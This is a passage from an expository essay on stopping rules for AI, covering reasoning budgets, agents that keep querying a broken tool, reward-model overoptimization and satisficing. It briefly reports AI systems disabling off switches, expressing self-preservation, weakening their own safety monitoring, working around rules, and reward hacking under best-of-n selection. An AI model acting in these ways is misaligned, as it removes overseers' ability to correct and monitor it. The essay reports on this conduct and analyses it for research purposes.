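Russell later became one of the best-known critics of giving machines fixed objectives. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he dated the change to about 2013, when he realized that the field had been thinking about AI the wrong way. Researchers had defined an intelligent machine as one whose actions achieve its goals, and left people to supply the goals. "It works when machines are stupid," he said, because people can reset the machine and correct a bad objective. A machine more intelligent than people might prevent them from doing so. On this account, fixed objectives had been tolerable because the machines were weak, much as the machine's slowness protected the senders of the letters.

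Russell continued to support bounded optimality after he took up this concern, and restated the case for it in 2016. In the 2017 interview he named it and his work on metareasoning as the work from the late 1980s and early 1990s that he was most proud of. He also described there the danger of very competent machines whose objectives have solutions that people would hate. He did not present either idea as an answer to the other. Bounded optimality was his answer to what a finite machine can aim for, while the later work concerns whose objective it should pursue.

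In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls building machines to pursue fixed objectives the "standard model" of AI and considers it a mistake. His alternative is the assistance game. In its simplest form, a person and a robot act together, and the robot's job is to maximize the person's reward function, which only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible function and revises them as it observes what the person says and does.

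Suppose, for example, that the mail sorter has time to run either the medium or the slow procedure, but the slow one involves reading people's letters and the sorter isn't sure whether they mind. It assigns a 90% chance that they don't, which would make the slow procedure worth 0.7, and a 10% chance that they object strongly, which would make it worth −1. On average the slow procedure is worth 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.53, slightly more than the medium procedure's 0.5, so the sorter reads the letters if it can't find out more.

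Now suppose it can ask someone first, at a cost of 0.02. If the person agrees, it uses the slow procedure, and if the person objects, it uses the medium one. Asking is then worth:

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.66

The sorter therefore asks. This illustrates Russell's point that uncertainty about the objective matters only if the machine can learn more about it. Otherwise the machine can average the possible objectives and treat the result as a fixed objective.

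A similar argument applies to the off switch, which a delivery robot with a fixed objective may have reason to disable. A machine that is unsure of the objective can treat being switched off by a person as evidence that it was about to do something wrong. Russell reports results showing that such a machine has no incentive to resist and will generally avoid changing things whose value to people it does not know. A related result, that such a machine will not leave people worse off on average, depends on assumptions about its initial probabilities. If the mail sorter started out certain that people are happy for it to read their letters, asking would have no value, so it would read them without asking.

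The machine in an assistance game is still a maximizer. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates the principles of his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the first of which gives the machine a single objective, to maximize the realization of human preferences. The improvement comes from the machine's objective and the information it has about that objective, not from limits on its computing power.

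Bounded optimality and assistance games are therefore compatible. A designer could use an assistance game to define the utility and then look for the best program a real machine can run. But the machine's caution would then depend partly on how long it takes to get an answer. In the mail example, asking improves the result by 0.15 before accounting for the delay. If the delay reduces utility by more than 0.15, the best program reads the letters without asking. Someone has to set the value of the time saved, and setting it too high would undo some of the caution that the uncertainty was supposed to create.

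Russell comes closest to connecting bounded optimality with safety when he discusses the limits of human reasoning. The robot in an assistance game learns what a person wants from what the person does, but people often choose actions that don't get them what they want. If the robot assumed that people were perfectly rational, it would conclude that someone who made a losing move in chess wanted to lose. Russell says that the machine must therefore take account of how people think, including how they break large goals into smaller ones because they cannot plan everything at once. Resource-rational psychology tries to provide models of this kind, so bounded optimality may prove more useful to safety as a description of people than as a design for machines.

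## Do today's language-model agents stop when they should?

A language model produces text one token at a time, so longer text takes more computation. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps them solve harder problems in mathematics and programming. Other systems improve their answers by sampling many and keeping the one that scores highest. Either way, somebody has to decide how much computation to use on each question, much as Dean and Boddy's robot had to decide how long to analyze each object on its conveyor belt.

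### Thinking budgets and cutoffs

The usual control is a thinking budget, a cap on the number of tokens a model may use before it answers. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) describes such a run as ending either when the model finishes or when the budget runs out. If the budget runs out first, there may be no answer at all, as when a contract algorithm gets less time than it needs.

A contract works only if the program fits its work to the agreed time, and language models do this only loosely. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked nine models for different amounts of reasoning. The models generally reasoned longer when asked for more, but the correlation was modest. A service that must reply on time therefore needs a model that can also answer from unfinished reasoning.

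Standard training gives a model little practice at answering well when stopped early, because it rewards only the final answer and counts reasoning that overruns the limit as a failure. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, applied Dean and Boddy's idea. They cut the model's reasoning off at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, had it answer from what it had written so far, and rewarded the average score. When all four cutoffs count equally, reasoning that supports the right answer from token 3,000 onward scores 3/4 and reasoning that supports it only from token 7,000 scores 1/4, whereas standard training would give both full marks.

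They trained a small model on about 40,000 math problems and tested it on five other sets. The table gives its average accuracy, first over 32 cutoffs and then at the full budget.

| Training | All cutoffs | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.8% | 45.6% |
| Standard method | 43.0% | 50.7% |
| New method, rewarded only at 8,000 tokens | 44.9% | 52.7% |
| New method, rewarded equally at four cutoffs | 46.0% | 52.5% |

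Compared with standard training, the model answered better when stopped early and did no worse with the full budget. But rewarding answers at several cutoffs accounts for only 1.1 points of the 3-point gain in the first column. The rest came from other changes, including separate training in drawing an answer from unfinished reasoning. *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) develops the approach by changing the mix of budgets as the model improves.

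The same kind of cutoff can measure a performance profile. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) describes a test that truncates a model's reasoning at successively later checkpoints and prompts for a final answer at each one. The tasks include trip planning, where a partly worked-out itinerary can still be useful.

Qi and colleagues also proved that a model's average score over all cutoffs can't exceed its score at full length, so raising the average should help at full length too. The proof assumes that, with the best possible summary, longer reasoning never makes the expected answer worse, which is not always true of real models.

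### When more reasoning makes the answer worse

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested two open models on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. If a model was about to finish before its token budget ran out, they added "Wait" to make it continue. The better model, a version of R1, got 28.2% right with 500 tokens, 46.5% with 4,000, 55.8% with 12,000 and 54.9% with 16,000. The final drop is about half a problem, so the plateau is better established than the decline.

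On one counting problem, the model had the correct answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 tokens it had rechecked its work, wrongly concluded that it had counted some cases twice, and changed the answer to 198. On another set of problems, graded by difficulty, the best budget was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level and 7,500 for the hardest, so a single cap suits few of the problems.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, studied models that keep reasoning after they reach the right answer. They called this overthinking verbose if the model still ends with that answer and harmful if it ends with a wrong one. They found these cases by cutting off the reasoning after each line and making the model answer. One model, MM-Eureka, got 72.8% of a set of visual math problems right, and would have got 82.4% if it had always stopped at its first correct answer.

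No real system can use that stopping rule, because it requires knowing the right answer in advance. It also counts lucky guesses as successes. Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck is not the main explanation, since models lost a correct answer more often on open questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where guessing is easier. Practical early-stopping methods cut verbose overthinking by up to half but did not reduce harmful overthinking.

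Gema and colleagues built tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy, a pattern known as inverse scaling. The simplest task is to count the fruits, an apple and an orange, in a prompt that also contains irrelevant probability puzzles. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as it reasoned longer. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was steadier, perhaps partly because it wrote less. Accuracy did not fall this way on standard arithmetic tests.

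DeepSeek R1's accuracy seemed to fall most as its reasoning got longer. When the researchers ranked five attempts at each question by length, it fell from 70% on the shortest to 30% on the longest. But it did not fall when they set the reasoning budget themselves, so R1's long reasoning may have been a result of confusion rather than its cause.

Longer reasoning also led Claude Sonnet 4 to express self-preservation more often in answers to test questions, though the test did not measure how the model would act.

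These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so it is unclear whether the leading models of late 2026 still lose accuracy in this way. Training can remove the effect in at least some systems. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes models that got worse, or no better, at answering questions about sound when they reasoned for longer. After the researchers rewarded the reasoning process as well as the answer, accuracy rose with reasoning length up to a peak of about 77%.

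### Charging for reasoning during training

A more direct remedy is to train the model on the value of computation. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) takes this quantity from Russell and Wefald. As *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) explains, the reward for a piece of reasoning is:

reward = log P(right answer with the reasoning) − log P(right answer without it) − γ × tokens

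The designer chooses γ, the penalty per token. Suppose γ is 0.001. If reasoning raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39, which offsets the penalty for up to about 1,390 tokens. If the probability rises only from 0.90 to 0.95, the gain offsets the penalty for about 54 tokens. Models trained on this reward wrote shorter reasoning for easy problems and longer reasoning for hard ones.

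Unlike Russell and Wefald's formula, this one scores the reasoning after it is complete and requires the right answer. The model has to use many scored examples to learn when reasoning is likely to be worthwhile, as Callaway and colleagues' program did. How the designer penalizes length also matters. Qi and colleagues tried a simpler penalty that deducted points from correct answers for their length. It shortened the reasoning but lowered accuracy and made training unstable.

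### Agents with a broken search tool

A tool can also stop being useful to an agent without reporting an error. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice this and whether they then stop querying the tool.

The experiment used 300 questions, each with its own collection of ten paragraphs, two of which contained the facts needed to answer it. An agent could search, look up a keyword or submit an answer, with at most eight actions. When the search tool failed, it returned a paragraph from a different question's collection. The tool either worked throughout, failed throughout, failed for the first one, two or three results and then recovered, or failed from the third result onward. Neither an agent that gave up at the first bad result nor one that never gave up would do well across these six conditions.

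After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model, in the copy only, whether the result had been useful. The judgments were accurate. When the tool was failing, every model whose judgments they recorded called its results useless 97–100% of the time. Most models also recognized a useful paragraph when it first appeared, so they were not calling everything useless.

The agents did not reliably act on these judgments. The second column below shows how often an agent answered on its own after judging five results in a row useless, in cases where the tool never recovered. The other columns show average success across the six conditions, first for the unaided agent and then with a rule that forced it to answer at that point.

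| Agent | Answered after five useless results | Success alone | Success with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 of 122 | 19.2% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 of 282 | 26.3% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 292 | 44.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19 of 284 | 50.9% | 57.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 284 | 50.1% | 59.8% |
| Search-R1 | 29 of 165 | 40.3% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (100 questions) | Not recorded | 63.2% | 65.3% |

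Most of the agents searched until they ran out of actions, even when they could have answered from memory. When the rule forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer, it got 114 of the 284 questions right. The three smallest models were right 15–17% of the time when made to answer after five useless results, and at most 7% of the time when they kept going. Without help, only Claude Sonnet 5 used the evidence to some extent in deciding when to stop, and it still ran out of actions on 29 of the 65 questions where the rule would have stopped it.

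An agent might keep searching because it overestimates the chance that the next search will succeed. To test this, Zhang and colleagues asked three models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Such overestimates did not explain why the models kept searching. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favored answering.

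### What the prompts changed

The original prompt did not mention the limit of eight actions or say that a missing answer counted as wrong, so continuing could have been reasonable. But when the researchers added this information, the three smallest models mostly waited until their last action to answer. With a limit of 16, they waited until the sixteenth and made about twice as many searches on a failing tool without succeeding more often.

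This is why success rates alone can't show what an agent is responding to. Zhang and colleagues compared agents' decisions at the same step after different histories. An agent that stops because of accumulating evidence should answer more often after an unbroken run of useless results than after a history that includes a useful one. The four general-purpose open models, left alone, answered slightly less often after the unbroken run. An earlier useful result is itself a good reason to answer, but a separate analysis that accounted for this still found that the three smallest models became no more likely to answer as useless results accumulated.

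Other prompts had mixed effects. When told it could answer from memory, Qwen3-8B answered too soon, often before a recovering tool had returned a real result. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed a written instruction to answer after five useless results, while Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B answered early regardless of their own judgments. Showing the three smallest models a running count of useless results did not make them use that count to decide when to stop. With reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions with a failing tool, compared with 11% with it off, but it was just as hasty when the tool was about to recover.

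The rule worked because the program running the agent enforced it. After the agent judged five results in a row useless, the program removed the search actions, so the agent could only answer. With the rule, agents stopped at about the same point whether they were allowed eight actions or 16. Qwen2.5-7B stopped early because it often gave up after one useless result even without the rule. A crude check for words shared between the question and the result worked about as well as the agent's own judgment.

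The enforced rule was not always the best choice. Telling Qwen2.5-7B its budget raised its success rate to 32.8%, compared with 23.7% under the rule and 37.5% with both. Claude Haiku 4.5 did about 5 points better when the prompt put a price on each search than under the rule, although its decisions to stop then had little to do with the evidence. The threshold of five also suits a tool that recovers within three failures. When the tool recovered only after five, Qwen3-8B did about 21 points worse with the rule and Qwen3-32B about 14 points worse.

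### Predictions that failed

Zhang and colleagues wrote down their predictions before the tests they covered, though they did not deposit them with an outside registry. They added the same-step comparison after seeing earlier results, so they repeated the main tests on 300 new questions, and all 19 predictions held. Several others failed:

- Claude Sonnet 5's average gain from the rule was not statistically significant (p = 0.051). Its gain with a permanently failing tool, from 40% to 51%, was.
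- The rule was supposed to do little harm when the tool worked or recovered. Qwen3-8B narrowly missed this standard when the tool recovered after one, three or four failures.
- For Qwen2.5-7B, the rule did not clearly beat permission to answer from memory, and it did 12 points worse than showing the running count. The model also answered earlier than predicted with 16 actions, and fell short on a measure of evidence-based stopping in two repeat runs.
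- Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B responded to the written rule more than predicted, and Qwen3-32B also responded to the price. An older measure, which can mistake the passage of time for evidence, rose unexpectedly when Qwen3-32B had permission to answer or knew its budget.
- None of the four general-purpose open models met the standard for doing nearly as well with the written rule as with the enforced one.
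- Search-R1, which its developers had trained to search, called 89% of real results useless, so its judgments were not a valid signal. It also answered after five useless results on 18% of questions, when the prediction was under 10%.
- The researchers expected the rule to hurt all four of these open models when the tool recovered after five failures, but it hurt only two.
- In one repeat run, Qwen3-8B did not meet the standard for doing as well with the rule and a stated budget as with the rule alone. In another test, reading judgments from Qwen3-32B's written reasoning gave it no advantage over a stated budget once searches had a price.

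Many of the failures involve Qwen2.5-7B. Its main problem was answering too early, which a rule against searching too long can't fix. The main result also held on a fact-checking task, where the rule raised success by 13 to 20 points. But the researchers simulated every tool failure, and no one has shown that the same threshold works with real tools.

### Persistence outside the laboratory

In these agents, recognizing that effort is wasted and acting on it are separate abilities. A designer can supply the second with an external rule, as Hansen and Zilberstein did with their monitor. The rule needs only a usable signal and a way to remove an action from the agent's options.

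Deployed agents can also persist in ways that waste no effort. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI said in October that agents that weakened its safety monitoring during tasks might have shown "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation yet. THE Journal reported in September 2026 that Microsoft's draft code of conduct requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes the code as focused on human control.

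Counting useless results would not enforce that requirement, because an agent that gets around a restriction may be making steady progress, in which case the count would never reach five. To stop such an agent, the designer has to limit which actions it may take, however promising they look.

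## Does stopping optimization early protect against a wrong objective?

A designer may want to stop a system early, even if it is wasting no effort, because its goal may be wrong. Pursuing a proxy objective often does good at first and harm later, so stopping before the harm begins might keep most of the good.

### Rise, peak and fall

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates the pattern with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of their levels. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximize revenue plus engagement.

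Suppose revenue and engagement both start at 1 and the other two at 7. The system then raises the first pair at the expense of the second:

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The best place to stop is at a proxy score of 10, well short of the maximum of 14.1. At the start, a small gain in revenue reduces diversity by only a seventh of the gain, but by the fifth row it reduces diversity by seven times the gain. The proxy score rises throughout, so it can't be used on its own to find the best stopping point.

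Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimizing a fixed proxy eventually lowers true value if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Second, some attribute the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. Optimization then eventually brings true value down to any given level, however low, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every optimization algorithm and every choice of which attributes to omit.

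The designer can't use the theorem to decide when to stop. A designer who knows nothing about how the system raises the proxy can guarantee no loss only by switching the system off immediately, because it might sacrifice a lot of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue. If the system never wastes resources, a proxy made up of the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources improves the true value at first. After that, a person has to stop the system or give it a new proxy. In the example, revenue and engagement are the right proxy until all four levels reach 5, but recognizing that point requires measuring diversity and well-being.

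### A stopping rule with a guarantee

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a stopping point that a designer could calculate. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. The researchers built small simulated worlds, such as grids, trees and a walk beside a cliff. They gave each world a true reward and several proxy rewards that differed from it by varying amounts. As they optimized each proxy more strongly, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

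Their explanation is geometric. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. If we describe each policy by how often it leads to each action in each situation, it becomes a point in a space with many dimensions, and the possible policies together fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and policies further in that direction earn more. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, moving straight in the proxy's direction raises both rewards.

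Eventually the path reaches a face of the solid and has to slide along it. The proxy reward still rises, but if the path now points more than 90° away from the direction of the true reward, the true reward falls. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the risk of this grows as optimization continues.

The stopping rule needs one fact about the proxy's error, an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If the path is at an angle φ to the proxy, it is at most φ + θ from the true reward. The true reward can fall only if that sum exceeds 90°, which is the same as:

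cos φ < sin θ

The program can calculate cos φ by dividing the proxy reward gained per unit of distance by the reward it would gain per unit of distance if it moved straight along the proxy. It should stop before the first step where cos φ is below sin θ.

For example, if θ is 30°, the threshold is 0.5. A path 45° from the proxy gains proxy reward at 71% of the full rate, so the program continues, and the true reward is at most 75° from the path. A path 70° from the proxy gains only 34%, so the program stops, because the true reward could be 100° away. If θ were 60°, the threshold would be 0.87, and the program would stop at the 45° path.

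In the experiments, where the researchers knew the true reward, the rule prevented every fall in it. The rule also gave up a lot of true reward, with average losses ranging from about 10% in randomly generated worlds to about 44% in the cliff world. Losses varied widely between runs. The median in the random worlds was only about 0.1%, but some runs in every kind of world lost almost everything. The rule is cautious because it stops as soon as reward could fall under any reward function within the angle θ, even if it would still rise under nearly all the others. Losses tended to be small when θ was small, which is also when a fall in true reward is least likely.

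The program stops earlier than it needs to if the designer sets θ too high, but if θ is too low, the true reward may fall as far as it would have without the rule.

### Best-of-n sampling

Language models offer a simpler way to adjust the amount of optimization. Developers often train a reward model, which scores answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes *n* answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. With *n* = 1 there is no selection, and increasing *n* adds optimization without retraining.

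Suppose 20% of a model's answers are good and 79% are ordinary, and the reward model correctly scores them 8 and 5. The other 1% are worthless but look impressive, and the reward model scores them 10. The system returns a worthless answer whenever the sample contains one. Otherwise it returns a good answer, unless all *n* are ordinary. The average true value is therefore:

8 × 0.99ⁿ − 3 × 0.79ⁿ

This is 5.55 for a single answer, peaks at 6.95 when *n* is 10, and falls to 4.2 at 64 and 0.6 at 256. The average score of the chosen answer keeps rising, from 5.65 to 9.8. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

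Researchers measure the amount of selection by how far it moves the system from the language model's original behavior. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. For best-of-n it is:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

It grows slowly, from 1.4 at *n* = 10 to 5.9 at 1,000 and 10 at 60,000.

### Experiments with reward models

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a "gold" standard in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers by the proxy's score and tracked the gold score, which followed this curve:

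R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results with *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for *n* up to 60,000.

Larger proxy models and more training data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimization, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from selection and peaked at almost the same KL. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve but used far more KL, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for another. Penalizing distance had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement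 learning formula also fits training methods that use no separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as:

√min(log M, K)

*M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and *K* is the KL divergence the designer allows. Once *K* passes roughly log *M*, more optimization can't gain much and risks selecting for the proxy's errors.

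They tested the dependence on *M* with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and values of *n* up to 8,192. The highest gold score for each proxy followed √log *M* closely, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 with error-free labels and about 0.95 when a third of the labels were wrong. For the smallest proxies, however, log *M* fit about equally well. Under the √log *M* law, more data improves safety slowly, since 500 times as many comparisons raise √log *M* by only 40%.

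### Whether the curve turns down at all

The fall depends on the reward model's largest errors. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the average true value under best-of-n as:

V(n) = ∫ from 0 to 1 of Q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du

Q(u) is the average true quality of answers whose score has rank *u*, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The factor n · uⁿ⁻¹ gives most of the weight to answers with the highest scores. When *n* is 64, about half of the chosen answers come from the top 1% of scores. A reward model that ranks most answers well can therefore still pick bad ones if its errors are in that top 1%.

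Suppose each score is the true quality plus an independent random error. If the errors follow a bell curve, more selection keeps helping. If large errors are somewhat more common, the benefit levels off. If extreme errors are common enough, a very high score says almost nothing about quality, and the average quality of the selected answers falls back to that of a random answer. If the errors are instead largest for bad answers, selection can end up worse than random, even when the errors follow a bell curve.

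Khalaf and colleagues argued that the true value, V, changes direction at most once as *n* grows, which would make the peak easy to find. Gui and colleagues showed that this needs a further condition. V can't change direction more often than Q does, so V is guaranteed to have a single peak only if Q has at most one.

Gui and colleagues then examined 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers was no worse than average. The six exceptions were all in programming. One model, Eurus-RM-7B, did best at *n* = 2 and lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by *n* = 32. Selecting with three others lowered accuracy from the start, by up to 17.1 points, so it was best not to select with them at all.

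### The missing information

In the example with worthless answers, the best *n* was 10. If only one answer in 1,000 were worthless, and the rest of the 1% were ordinary, the best *n* would be 20. If the answers that score 10 were really worth 10, quality would never be a reason to stop. This last case produces the same scores as the original, so a rule based only on scores would stop at the same point in both. The right stopping point depends on the gap between the proxy and the truth, which the designer doesn't know.

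A rule that stops early to save money does not protect against a wrong objective. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) gives the ideal version of such a rule, which generates answers one at a time and stops once the best score passes a threshold. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the threshold is the same as in the house sale, and the rule needs an average of 5.5 answers to match the average score of best-of-10. It still selects for high scores as strongly as best-of-10 does. In the example, it would stop as soon as it drew a worthless answer that scored 10. Its threshold also depends on the cost of each answer, which should not affect a stopping point chosen for safety.

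One reply is to bound the proxy's error. Karwowski and colleagues use their angle as the bound, and suggest estimating it from the method and data used to build the proxy, or from expert judgments of the true reward. The amount of training data is a rougher guide. But Aouad and colleagues found each peak by checking the gold scores, and their formula alone does not give the best *n* for a new system.

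### Using a few trusted evaluations

The designer can also measure the gap on a sample. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune uses answers that have both a proxy score and a trusted score to calculate the *n* at which further selection stops helping. They tested it on 60,000 answers to a single prompt. The proxy matched the trusted score except among the answers it scored highest, where a higher proxy score meant a lower trusted one. As *n* grew, the trusted score of the selected answers rose and then fell, and HedgeTune found the peak.

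Khalaf and colleagues ran a more realistic experiment with 800 prompts and 12,600 answers to each. An established reward model supplied the trusted scores, and the proxies were small models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. The experiment showed that an ordinary search over settings can also find a good stopping point. When the proxy disagreed with the trusted score throughout, the best setting was to not use the proxy to select answers at all.

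Gui and colleagues used half of their data to decide whether to lower *n* and by how much, and the other half to test the result. Compared with always using 32 answers, this raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points in the six bad combinations, but by less than 1 point across all 65. Picking an answer at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked, worked about as well, so finding the exact stopping point was not essential.

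Softer selection does not always help much. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots, with 75 candidates per choice. The benefit was modest, and no setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding safety-constraint violations.

A sample also can't rule out errors that are too rare to appear in it. If one answer in 10,000 is worthless but gets the top score, best-of-32 will pick such an answer about 0.3% of the time, and best-of-10,000 about 63% of the time. Gui and colleagues therefore warn against extending a rising curve beyond the number of answers tested. The risk also depended on which language model wrote the answers, so replacing either that model or the scoring model calls for a new test.

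Karwowski and colleagues propose using trusted evaluations during optimization. Whenever their stopping rule applies, the designer uses these evaluations to obtain a more accurate proxy, with a smaller angle between it and the true reward, and then resumes optimizing. They proved that this process reaches the best policy for the true reward if the evaluations can reduce the error toward zero. That condition fails for goals that people can't evaluate reliably.

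### Choosing pessimistically

A designer can also keep *n* large and distrust the scores of unusual answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. Its predictions are poor for unusual answers, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of its error from each answer's score.

They tested this with a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table shows accuracy at the best *n*, then at *n* = 512.

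| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the fall on every test, although the researchers had trained the network only on answers to GSM8K problems. But on the other two tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best, so part of the penalty's success there came from overriding a poor reward model.

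The designer still has to choose the penalty's strength. On GSM8K, accuracy at *n* = 512 was 72.5% with a weak penalty and 81.0% with a strong one, but comparing them required knowing the correct answers. A penalty on unusual answers also penalizes answers that are unusual because they are better. Yu and colleagues make this objection to an earlier method that keeps the whole distribution of answers close to the original.

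Whether such caution is worthwhile depends on how bad the failures are. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that plain best-of-n is close to optimal for beating a rival answer as often as possible, but not for achieving the highest average value. The first measure counts a disastrous answer as one loss, no matter how much damage it does.

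## Would a satisficing agent stay modest?

A designer who doesn't know where a proxy objective goes wrong can't tell when to stop optimizing it. The designer could instead give the agent a modest target that it can reach through ordinary behavior. An agent that needs only nine paperclips seems to have no reason to take over a steel mill. But an agent can accept less than the best for different reasons, and one of those reasons disappears as machines improve.

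### Satisficing as a means and as an end

Many economists and philosophers hold that satisficing makes sense only as part of a larger effort to do as well as possible. Slote (2009), in *Two Views of Satisficing*, calls this the instrumental conception. On this view, people may settle for less when they can't maximize, or when settling in one area helps them do better overall. The alternative is to be content with enough for its own sake. Slote has used the example of a house seller who is moving away and wants a good price, not the best price the market is likely to offer.

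The same choice can fit either description. Metapsychology's review of *Satisficing and Maximizing*, the collection that includes Slote's essay, describes Kate, who declines a friend's chocolates after a good meal because she has had enough. If she is watching her weight or wants to get back to work, she is giving up a little pleasure for what the philosopher David Schmidtz calls a "global optimum". If she would refuse even with nothing else at stake, she is satisficing for its own sake.

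Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *On Settling* presents a similar contrast as two lines on a graph of effort and payoff. A vertical line limits the effort, as when someone spends one weekend looking for an apartment and takes the best one they find. The reviewer calls this constrained maximizing. A horizontal line sets the payoff that ends the search, as when someone takes the first apartment with two bedrooms and an affordable rent.

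If an AI system satisfices only to save effort, its best aspiration level rises toward the maximum as searching takes less effort. With fast enough hardware, the system would be hard to tell from a maximizer. A safety case therefore needs an agent whose target would stay the same even if searching took no effort.

Some philosophers doubt that such an agent could be rational. In *Satisficing and optimality* (1998), Michael Byron starts from the common idea that practical reason only finds means to our ends, and asks how means and ends must be related. If rationality always requires the best means, satisficing can only be a way to save effort. In *Why Ethical Satisficing Makes Sense and Rational Satisficing Doesn't*, Dreier (2009) draws on decision theory, where an agent's preferences determine its utilities. If Kate leaves the chocolates, the natural conclusion is that leaving them has the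 higher utility for her, so there is no separate measure of the good by which she settled for less.

This objection matters less for machines. A designer can write a formula, call the result *U*, and program the machine to stop once *U* reaches nine. The machine will run whether or not philosophers would call it rational, and the safety question is what it will do.

### Two designs for a modest machine

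The best-known argument against satisficing as a safety measure comes from a short forum post. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, imagined a machine whose utility is the number of paperclips it makes and whose target is an expected utility of nine. It is content once it is 90% sure of having made ten paperclips, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. Armstrong distinguished this satisficer from a maximizer whose utility stops rising at a certain level. With a cap of nine, the two rules are:

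Satisficer: accept any plan with E[paperclips] ≥ 9

Capped maximizer: choose the plan with the highest E[min(paperclips, 9)]

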